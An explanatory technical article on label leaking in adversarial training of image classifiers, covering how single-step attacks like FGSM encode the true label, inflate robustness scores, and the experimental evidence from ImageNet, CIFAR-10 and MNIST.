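# Label leaking in adversarial training: how single-step attacks give away the label and inflate robustness scores

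## What is label leaking?

Label leaking occurs when a machine learning model is more accurate on inputs that an attack has altered to mislead it than on the originals. It appears mostly in image classifiers trained to withstand such attacks. The attack uses each image's correct label to choose the alterations, which end up carrying traces of that label. A model trained on many altered images can learn to use these traces. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) named the effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* after observing it in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

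Label leaking mainly harms the measurement of robustness. A model's score under attack should indicate how well the model would perform against someone trying to make it fail, and it cannot do so if the attack itself helped raise the score.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its prediction. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, so its list has 3,072 entries. The function depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$.

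Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the model does on image $x$ when the label is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y$. If the true label is "dog", the loss is about 0.1 when the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

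The same calculation works with the parameters held fixed and the image free to vary. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would increase the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would. The loss depends on the label $y$ as well as the image, so computing this gradient requires choosing a label, which makes label leaking possible.

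### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 in one paper is about 0.031 in another.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with the number of pixels, even if each pixel changes only slightly. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight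 size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.031, the output moves by about 0.95. Random noise of the same size barely moves the output, because its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

Their attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{true}))$$

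The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss on the true label, and leaves a pixel unchanged where the gradient is zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

An attacker may prefer to push the model towards a particular wrong answer. The targeted single step does this:

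$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{target}))$$

The minus sign means that the step lowers the loss on the target label, which makes the model more inclined to predict it.

The least-likely-class step is the same formula with the target chosen by the model's own probabilities:

$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})), \qquad y_{LL} = \arg\min_y p(y \mid x)$$

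The one-step least-likely class method pushes the image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so it doesn't need the true label. Papers often abbreviate it to "step l.l.".

All of these are single-step attacks: they compute one gradient and take one step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard multi-step attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y_{true}))\right)$$

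PGD takes repeated small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and uses the projection $\Pi$ to bring back any pixel that has moved outside the set of allowed perturbations $S$. It can begin from the image itself or from the image plus random noise within the budget (a random start). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained their CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale.

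### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made afresh from its current parameters. The loop runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their true labels.
2. Run the chosen attack on some or all of the images, using the model as it stands at that moment.
3. Put the altered images in place of the originals, with the true labels still attached as the correct answers.
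4. Compute the loss on this batch and update the parameters to lower it.
5. Return to the first step with a new batch.

Details differ between papers. Kurakin and colleagues used batches of 32 images, altered half of them, and gave each altered image a weight of 0.3 in the loss against 1 for an unmodified one. They also drew a random budget for every image, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. Mądry and colleagues replaced every image. They wrote the whole procedure as a single problem:

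$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep that loss low on average. FGSM solves the inner problem roughly, by treating the loss as linear around the image. PGD comes closer to a solution but needs one gradient computation per step.

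In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise left it at 86.2% or higher. Single-step versions remain in use because they need less computation. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, found that several carefully designed single-step methods came close to or outperformed a multi-step method on CIFAR-10, in roughly a third to a half of the training time.

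When adversarial training uses FGSM, the true label is used to compute the direction of the perturbation in step 2 and is also the correct output in step 4. A network that could infer the label from the perturbation would lower its training loss without becoming more robust.

### Clean, adversarial and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack has modified them, so it depends on both the attack and the model. One MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. At a budget of 0.3, its adversarial accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

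Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. People usually want to know this number but usually can't compute it, because there are far too many possible perturbations to check. An attack searches only some of them, so it can miss a damaging one that a better attack would find. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound, because leaving the image unchanged is an allowed perturbation.

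Adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy is therefore a sign of a problem with the attack, since on at least some images the attacker would have done better by changing nothing. Kurakin and colleagues remarked that a successful attack should never push the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy above 1, because the adversary would then be "actually helpful".

Clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and robust accuracy can differ widely. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had a clean accuracy of 87.4% and an accuracy of 90.9% under FGSM, but 0.0% under PGD at the same budget of 8 out of 255. Its robust accuracy was therefore zero, to the precision given. Such a pattern usually involves gradient masking, in which the gradient at the input no longer points to damaging perturbations although they exist. The pattern also overlaps with catastrophic overfitting, in which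 accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during single-step training.

### Two meanings of the term

Most papers recognise label leaking when a model's overall accuracy is higher on adversarial examples than on clean ones. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) defines it this way, and *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the same criterion to diagnose it in its own models.

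Kurakin and colleagues also defined label leaking for single images. An image's label has leaked if and only if the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding example made without it. This definition doesn't use clean accuracy, so leaking can occur under one definition but not the other. The invented results below, for one model on four images, give an example.

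| Image | Unmodified | FGSM (uses the true label) | Least-likely-class step (does not use it) | Label leaked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Total right | 75% | 25% | 25% | 1 of 4 |

Accuracy under FGSM is far below clean accuracy, so the aggregate sign of leaking is absent, yet the label of image 1 has leaked. The aggregate sign can also appear when no label has leaked. Suppose the model classified all four images correctly under both attacks but misclassified the unmodified image 4. Adversarial accuracy would be 100% and clean accuracy 75%, but no label would count as leaked, because the model did just as well on the examples made without the true label.

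The situation in the table has occurred in practice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014 and found the most leaking at a budget of 0.3, with 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The classifier still made more errors on adversarial examples than on clean ones at that budget, which they think is why nobody had noticed the effect earlier.

The per-example definition is closer to the supposed cause, but it has two weaknesses. First, it does not specify which attack to compare against. If the comparison is FGSM with the model's predicted label in place of the true one, the two attacks produce identical adversarial examples for every image the model already classifies correctly, so none of those images can count as leaked. Second, an image can meet the definition even if the model has not learned to exploit the attack. Kurakin and colleagues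 put the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet at 63% to 69%, which leaves at least 31% of images classified correctly, while an undefended network (one trained only on unmodified images) classified 27.2% correctly under the least-likely-class step at a budget of 8 out of 255. If both figures describe the same kind of network, at least 3.8% of images meet the definition in a model that never trained on an adversarial example, because FGSM is the weaker attack on those images. A count of leaked labels therefore means little without the same count on an undefended model.

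Other papers use the term differently. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label leaking as higher accuracy at larger perturbations than at smaller ones. That is a poor test by itself, because even the undefended ImageNet network just mentioned rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubled from 8 to 16. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that leave a trained model unchanged and correct its internal representation of each image at test time. It uses "label leakage" for cases where the model was wrong on the unmodified image but is right after the attack and correction together. The attack is PGD and the defence involves no adversarial training, so this effect resembles label leaking in adversarial training more in its use of a perturbation computed from the true label than in its mechanism. "Label leakage" also has an unrelated meaning in federated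 learning, where participants train a joint model by sharing gradients instead of data. There it means that an observer can recover participants' private labels from those gradients, as *iDLG* (2020) demonstrated.

### Which label leaks

An attack can leak the label it used to compute its gradient. In FGSM this is the true label, so a network that can infer it from the perturbation has the correct answer. In a targeted attack it is the target label. If an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog to make a network classify it as "teapot", the perturbation may well contain information about teapots, but with 1,000 classes that does little to help the network identify the dog.

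An attack that uses the model's own prediction is an intermediate case. It doesn't use the dataset's labels, but whenever the prediction is correct, it computes its gradient from the true label anyway. The perturbation can therefore contain information about the true label even when the attack isn't given that label, and *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking with adversarial images made without the true labels.

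## How was the effect found, and how large is it?

Earlier researchers had used adversarial training mainly on small datasets. Kurakin and colleagues came across label leaking while testing whether the method would work on ImageNet with a large network called Inception v3. They tried several single-step attacks to generate training examples, and the effect appeared when they both trained and tested with FGSM.

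### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained on 50 machines for about 150,000 iterations, and adversarial examples made up half of each batch after the first 10,000. They drew the random budgets from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, dropping the sign and excluding values above 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale). About 72% of budgets drawn this way are below 8, so most training perturbations were small. They tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, none of which appear in the training set.

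The experiment compared two networks. One was trained and tested on FGSM examples, and the other was trained and tested on examples made with the least-likely-class step, which doesn't use the true label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its five most probable.

| Attack in training and testing | Measure | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
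|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | top-1 | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| FGSM | top-5 | 93.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Least-likely-class step | top-1 | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | top-5 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 90.3% |

At a budget of 8, the FGSM attack raised the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, from 76.6% to 88.7%, or about 6,050 more correct classifications across the 50,000 images. FGSM normally lowers accuracy on ImageNet. At the same budget, it cut an undefended network's accuracy from 76.8% to 37.9%.

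The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 50,000 test images, the 95% margin of error on each accuracy is about 0.4 points. Accuracy varies more than that between training runs, but still far too little to explain the gap. When Kurakin and colleagues trained another network with the least-likely-class step at a higher learning rate, its top-1 accuracies were all within 1.9 points of those in the table. Leaking also appeared in a separate FGSM-trained network, which after 90,000 iterations scored 74.9% on clean images and 85.3% on adversarial images with a budget of 8.

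The effect appears even with small perturbations. A budget of 2 changes each pixel value by less than 1% of its range, yet it raised top-1 accuracy by 9.6 points. Accuracy kept rising up to a budget of 8, although a larger budget should help the attacker. Accuracy also rose slightly between budgets of 2 and 8 for the network trained with the least-likely-class step, but it was never higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

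The comparison is limited because the two networks differ in both their training attack and their test attack. Kurakin and colleagues state that the effect disappears with attacks made without the true label, but they don't give the FGSM-trained network's accuracy under one. They also report a smaller effect with other single-step attacks that use the true label.

The effect was much harder to see on MNIST. The 79 leaked labels in the 2014 classifier were only 0.79% of the test images, and the attack lowered overall accuracy at all seven budgets that Kurakin and colleagues list, from 0.05 to 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. The 0.79% isn't directly comparable with the 12.1 points on ImageNet, because it counts images that meet the per-example definition, and Kurakin and colleagues published no such count for ImageNet.

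### The proposed explanation

Kurakin and colleagues hypothesised that a single-step attack using the true label applies a "very simple and predictable transformation", which the network can learn to recognise. As support, they noted that the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label, and also when it was iterative. They presumed that iterative attacks produce more varied perturbations, which are harder to recognise.

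Both observations fit the hypothesis, but neither tests it directly. A direct test would try to recover the label from the perturbation alone, or identify which features of the altered image the network relied on. If the evidence from iterative attacks comes from networks trained on iterative examples, it is also weaker than it looks, because the networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way gained no robustness to adversarial examples. A network that learned so little from its adversarial examples might show no leaking even if those examples did contain the label.

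### Accuracy under iterative attacks

The network trained with the least-likely-class step showed no sign of leaking in its overall accuracy, and it looked robust on the single-step test. In the main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues measured its accuracy at 77.6% on clean images and 74.5% on single-step adversarial images with a budget of 8. An undefended network scored 27.2% at the same budget. A deeper version of the trained network, with two additional blocks of layers, scored slightly higher, at 78.1% and 75.6%.

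They then attacked a network trained this way with an iterative version of the same method, which changes each pixel by 1 per step and recomputes the gradient after each step. With a budget of 16, the attack takes 20 steps.

| Top-1 accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the least-likely-class step | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
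| Undefended | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At the largest budget, adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Against an iterative version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network was less accurate than the undefended one at every budget (23.2% versus 25.9% at a budget of 16). Removing the true label from the training attack avoided the inflated score but did not make the network robust to stronger attacks.

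The 1.5% and the 88.7% under FGSM come from different networks, which were trained differently. Kurakin and colleagues showed that the FGSM score of the network that scored 88.7% was inflated, but they did not report its accuracy under any iterative attack, so their paper does not establish how robust it was.

### Confirmation on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Mądry and colleagues made that measurement on smaller datasets in 2017. They trained networks on FGSM examples and tested the same networks under both FGSM and PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used a standard design called a ResNet (the "simple" network below) and a version with layers ten times as wide. The budget was 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, with 20 PGD steps, and 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale on MNIST, with 40 PGD steps.

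| Dataset and network | Training examples | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple | unmodified | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |
| MNIST, large | unmodified | 99.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
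| MNIST, large | FGSM | 92.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, very large | unmodified | 99.2% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, very large | FGSM | 96.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% |

All four FGSM-trained networks scored 3.0 to 7.0 points higher under FGSM than on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have ranked the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks far above the PGD-trained ones, which were the only robust networks in the table. Mądry and colleagues also tried a random start, adding a small random perturbation before the FGSM step, but this didn't correct the ranking, and the FGSM-trained networks still scored 90.4% and 95.0% on CIFAR-10.

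The training losses support this finding. The simple CIFAR-10 network reached an average loss of 0.0115 on its FGSM training examples, equivalent to a typical probability of about 99% for the correct class. The same design trained against PGD had an average loss of 1.11, or a typical probability of about 33%. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* also reported higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones after FGSM training.

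These gaps are weaker evidence of leaking than the one on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues trained their FGSM networks without clean images, and the networks' clean accuracy was 2.8 to 6.3 points below that of the undefended networks. Part of each gap may therefore reflect poor performance on clean images, which were unfamiliar to the networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM never exceeded the clean accuracy of the undefended network with the same design. The ImageNet network, by contrast, was trained on both clean and altered images and lost little clean accuracy, yet under attack it scored about ten points higher than undefended networks did on clean images. That gain most likely came from the perturbation.

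Mądry and colleagues adopted the term label leaking but explained the effect differently. In their account, FGSM produces "a very restricted set of adversarial examples", and the network overfits to them. This explanation doesn't require the perturbation to contain the label. A network could learn to cancel the one kind of perturbation it keeps seeing. But perfect cancellation would only restore the network's accuracy on clean images, so cancellation alone can't explain a score above that.

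They also expected the problem to depend on the budget. When the budget is small, the loss is often close to linear within it, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against. The leaking at a budget of 2 on ImageNet is consistent with this, because that network had trained on budgets of up to 16.

### Attacks computed from another network

Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks on FGSM images computed from other networks' gradients. They wanted to study how well attacks transfer, but the results are relevant to label leaking too. The table gives the accuracy of the simple FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, which scored 87.4% on clean images.

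| Simple network used to compute the FGSM images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The tested network itself | 90.9% |
| An independently trained FGSM network | 90.7% |
| An undefended network | 64.2% |
| A PGD-trained network | 60.9% |

The attack used the true label to compute all these images, but this helped the tested network only when the gradient came from a network that had trained on FGSM examples. Evidently, the perturbation also has to take a form that the tested network has learned to handle, as Kurakin and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. On CIFAR-10, two networks with different random starting parameters apparently learned similar forms.

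This did not happen on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues tested an independently trained copy of the large FGSM-trained network on FGSM images made from the original. The copy's accuracy fell from 96.1% on clean images to 62.0%, while the original scored 99.9% on the same FGSM images. Whatever the original had learned about its own perturbations did little to help the copy, so the regularity may be shared between networks on one dataset and specific to each network on another.

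### Work since 2017

These experiments and their networks are now dated, but the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD is still a problem, which researchers now mostly study as catastrophic overfitting. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a more modern network, a ResNet-50, had almost no accuracy under PGD after training from scratch with FGSM at a budget of 8 on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. According to *SORA* (2026), such a collapse takes just a few epochs (passes through the training data).

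One recent explanation resembles the 2016 hypothesis. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. On this view, the network overfits to the single-step perturbation as it would to a trigger. However, a collapse under PGD is not itself evidence of label leaking, because a network can lose all its robustness without scoring higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

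## Why does a single gradient step encode the label?

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the label in a simple way. In a two-class linear classifier, one pixel of the perturbation is enough to identify the label. The relationship is less clear in deep networks, but it still exists.

### The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss

A classifier with $K$ classes first computes a score for each class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

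$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss on label $y$, $-\log p_y$, equals $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$, the score of class $k$, is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the label and $p_k$ otherwise. The gradient over all the scores is therefore $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is the one-hot label vector, with a 1 for class $y$ and a 0 for every other class.

The scores depend on the image through the Jacobian $J$, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each entry gives how fast that class's score changes with that pixel value. The chain rule combines the two:

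$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - e_y) = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

The model and the image determine $J$ and $p$, so the label affects the gradient only through $e_y$. Its influence is still large because the entries of $p - e_y$ sum to zero and only the label's entry is negative. The label's row of the Jacobian therefore gets as much weight, in absolute value, as all the other rows together.

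Suppose a model assigns an image a probability of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for everything else. If the true label is "dog", the weights are −0.3 for the dog row, +0.2 for the cat row and +0.1 in total for the rest, so FGSM lowers the dog score and raises mainly the cat score. If the true label is "cat", the weights are −0.8 for cat, +0.7 for dog and +0.1 in total for the rest, so FGSM changes the same image in roughly the opposite way, lowering the cat score and raising mainly the dog score.

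How strongly FGSM encodes the label does not depend on the model's confidence in that label. The gradient can also be written as $1 - p_y$ times the difference between a weighted average of the other classes' rows and the label's row. FGSM keeps only the signs, so the positive factor $1 - p_y$ drops out. A model that assigns the true label a probability of 0.999 has a very small gradient, but its FGSM perturbation is as large as any other, unless rounding makes the gradient exactly zero.

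For a given model and image, FGSM has at most $K$ possible outputs, one per label. Someone with the model and a clean CIFAR-10 image could compute all ten and see which one matches the altered image. A network in training receives only the altered image, so to infer the label from the perturbation, it needs a pattern that recurs across images with the same label.

### A linear classifier with two classes

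The recurring pattern is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the classifier compute a single score, $s = w \cdot x + b$, with a positive score meaning class 1. The cross-entropy loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -y \, \frac{1}{1 + e^{ys}} \, w$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class, which is always positive. Taking signs removes it, and the FGSM perturbation is

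$$\delta = -\epsilon \, y \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

The formula does not depend on the image, so only two perturbations are possible, one for each label, and they are exact opposites. Anyone who knows the sign of one non-zero weight can read the label from the change to that pixel, and every other pixel with a non-zero weight repeats the same information.

The label is harder to read from the altered image, where the perturbation is mixed with the picture. One method is to multiply each pixel value by the sign of its weight and add up the results. With $d$ pixel values and no zero weights, this projection is

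$$\mathrm{sign}(w) \cdot (x + \delta) = \mathrm{sign}(w) \cdot x - \epsilon \, d \, y$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, $\epsilon d$ is $0.0314 \times 3{,}072$, or about 96, so the perturbation lowers the projection by about 96 for one label and raises it by the same amount for the other. Whether this shift is large depends on how much the projection varies across clean images.

If each pixel value varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the clean projection has a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 14, and the label moves it by seven standard deviations. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar, though, and if their weights also share a sign, their variations add up instead of cancelling. The table gives the error rate of a threshold midway between the two labels when pixel values rise and fall together in groups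 whose weights share a sign. It treats the clean projection as normally distributed and unrelated to the label.

| Pixel values that vary together | Standard deviation of the clean projection | Shift caused by the label, in standard deviations | Labels misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all independent) | 14 | 7.0 | about 2 in a trillion |
| 12 (2 × 2 pixels, three colours) | 48 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 192 (8 × 8 pixels, three colours) | 192 | 0.5 | 31% |

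How easy the perturbation is to detect therefore depends on the weights. A fine-grained pattern of signs stands out against a natural image, while a pattern with large uniform patches resembles ordinary differences in brightness. In a useful classifier, the clean projection also tends to be higher for class 1, which counteracts the shift. The code doesn't help the classifier, because its own FGSM step always lowers its score for the true label.

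### What blurs the code in deep networks

The Jacobian of a linear model is the same for every image, but that of a deep network varies from image to image. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The Jacobian of such a network is a product of its weight matrices with the inactive units removed, so two images that activate different units have different Jacobians, even if both show dogs.

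How much this matters depends on how similar the Jacobians remain. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most such networks behave almost linearly over large regions of input space, which helps explain why one step is often enough to fool a network. But the proof concerns random weights, and a code shared between images also requires similar gradients at distant points. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness research, provides some evidence of this similarity. It describes a low-rank structure in the smallest perturbations that fool a network at different images, so a few common directions account for much of them.

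With more than two classes, the predicted probabilities also vary from image to image. If a model partly confuses one dog with a cat and another with a horse, FGSM pushes the first image towards "cat" and the second towards "horse". The two perturbations share the part that lowers the dog score and differ in the rest.

Taking signs also adds noise. A pixel whose gradient is almost zero moves as far as the pixel with the largest gradient, and small details of the image can determine its direction. Suppose that only 55% of the signs match the typical pattern for the label and that the mismatches are independent. The perturbation's projection on that pattern falls from 96 to 9.6, but the mismatches add a random variation of only 1.7, so the label can still be read from the perturbation alone almost without error. In the altered image, the clean image adds a variation of about 14, even if its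 pixels are independent. A simple threshold would then misread about a quarter of the labels. A deep network can do better, for example by filtering out the smooth parts of the picture. Still, success at reading isolated perturbations overstates how easily a network can read them during training.

Clipping pixel values to their valid range weakens the encoded label but doesn't erase it. An attack can't darken a pixel that is already black, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black. For those pixels only the upward steps remain, but the difference between raised and unchanged pixels still shows the gradient's signs, with half the contrast.

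A random start also removes only part of the code. Suppose the attack adds uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, takes a step of size $\epsilon$, and then clips the total change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Where the gradient is positive, the noise and the step add up to between 0 and $2\epsilon$, and clipping caps this sum at $\epsilon$. The final change there is never negative and averages $0.75\epsilon$. In the linear example, this lowers the average projection from 96 to 72. In a deep network, the noise also changes the point at which the attack computes the gradient, which can change the gradient's signs.

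### Predicting the label from the perturbation alone

An undated blog post, *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, tests on MNIST whether the signs of the loss gradient encode the label. The author computed these signs for each image, using the true label and a three-layer network with random, untrained weights, then trained a linear model to predict the digit from the signs alone. The post reports "96% validation error", which evidently means 96% accuracy, because guessing among ten digits produces only 90% error and the post treats the result as a success.

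The test is weaker evidence than it appears. An untrained network usually gives all ten digits similar probabilities, so $p - e_y$ is nearly the same for every image of a given digit, but training would make it vary. The gradient also contains information about the image itself, because the image determines which units are active and therefore the Jacobian. The linear model may have used this information to recognise some digits. Recomputing the gradients with random labels and checking whether the linear model could still identify the digit would separate the two sources, but the post describes no such control. It also asserts, without measuring it, that images with the same label have nearly the same Jacobian.

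Research on data poisoning provides more careful evidence. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied small perturbations that people can add to their images so that a model trained on the images learns nothing useful. Ordinary adversarial perturbations, computed from an already trained network, work well for this. Yu and colleagues separated the perturbations from the images, gave each one the label of the image it came from, and fitted simple models to them.

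| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Perturbations that raise the loss on the true label | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Perturbations towards a wrong label | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A linear model could identify the class of an image far better from its perturbation than from the image itself. The result hardly changed when the network used to compute the perturbations had smooth Tanh units instead of ReLU units. The linear model then scored 92.7% (second row). The perfect score for targeted perturbations is less surprising if each class had its own fixed target, because the target then identifies the original class.

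Yu and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same data they used to fit the models, so memorisation could have raised them. Memorisation can't easily explain the whole difference, because the same kinds of model fitted clean images much less well. The experiment also lacks the control missing from the MNIST test, so some of the 91.5% may reflect image content that influenced the gradient.

A network can also pick up such a pattern when it is mixed with a picture. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images with adversarial perturbations added. It classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% after normal training. They then replaced the perturbations with artificial noise that had a simple, linearly separable pattern for each class and did not depend on any model or image. Accuracy on clean images was 13.54%, close to guessing.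 The network had relied on a barely visible pattern and largely ignored the objects in the pictures. Such patterns are harder to exploit in adversarial training, because the attack recomputes the perturbations from the current model, and a pattern that helps at one point may have changed later.

### Learning what a class looks like from perturbations

Perturbations can contain more than an arbitrary code for the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images whose only reliable link to their labels was the perturbation, then tested the networks on normal images.

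1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a target label for each training image and perturb the image slightly until the network predicts that label.
3. Replace the image's true label with the target label, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The new networks nevertheless classified many clean test images correctly.

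| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence because each class has a fixed target. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so a network that learned from the visible objects would get the clean test images wrong. The network reached 43.7% accuracy on those images, so it must have learned about cats from the perturbations in images labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.

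Goh (2019) questioned part of this interpretation in *Robust Feature Leakage*, where "leakage" refers to image features, not label leaking. An attack towards "cat" might also slightly strengthen robust features of cats, which a small perturbation can't reverse. With random targets, the visible content doesn't favour any label, so even a faint trace of these features could teach a network something. Goh took ten robust features from a linear model, trained a classifier only on those, and tested it on clean CIFAR-10 images. It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed ones, where guessing would give 10%.

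Robust features therefore explain some of the accuracy with random targets, and Goh regarded 23.5% as a weak lower bound. He compared it with a total of 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure in the table is 63.3%. He found no such effect with fixed targets, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed that version partly to rule it out. The disagreement is secondary for label leaking, because on either reading the perturbation contains information about the label used to compute it.

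*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains geometrically how a second network can learn from a first network's adversarial examples without finding class features in the perturbations. In this model, natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and the first network's decision boundary runs close to that surface, just below the cats and just above the other class. The attack moves each image across the boundary. A second network trained on the moved images with the target labels ends up with nearly the same boundary. Here too, the label determines which way the attack moves the image.

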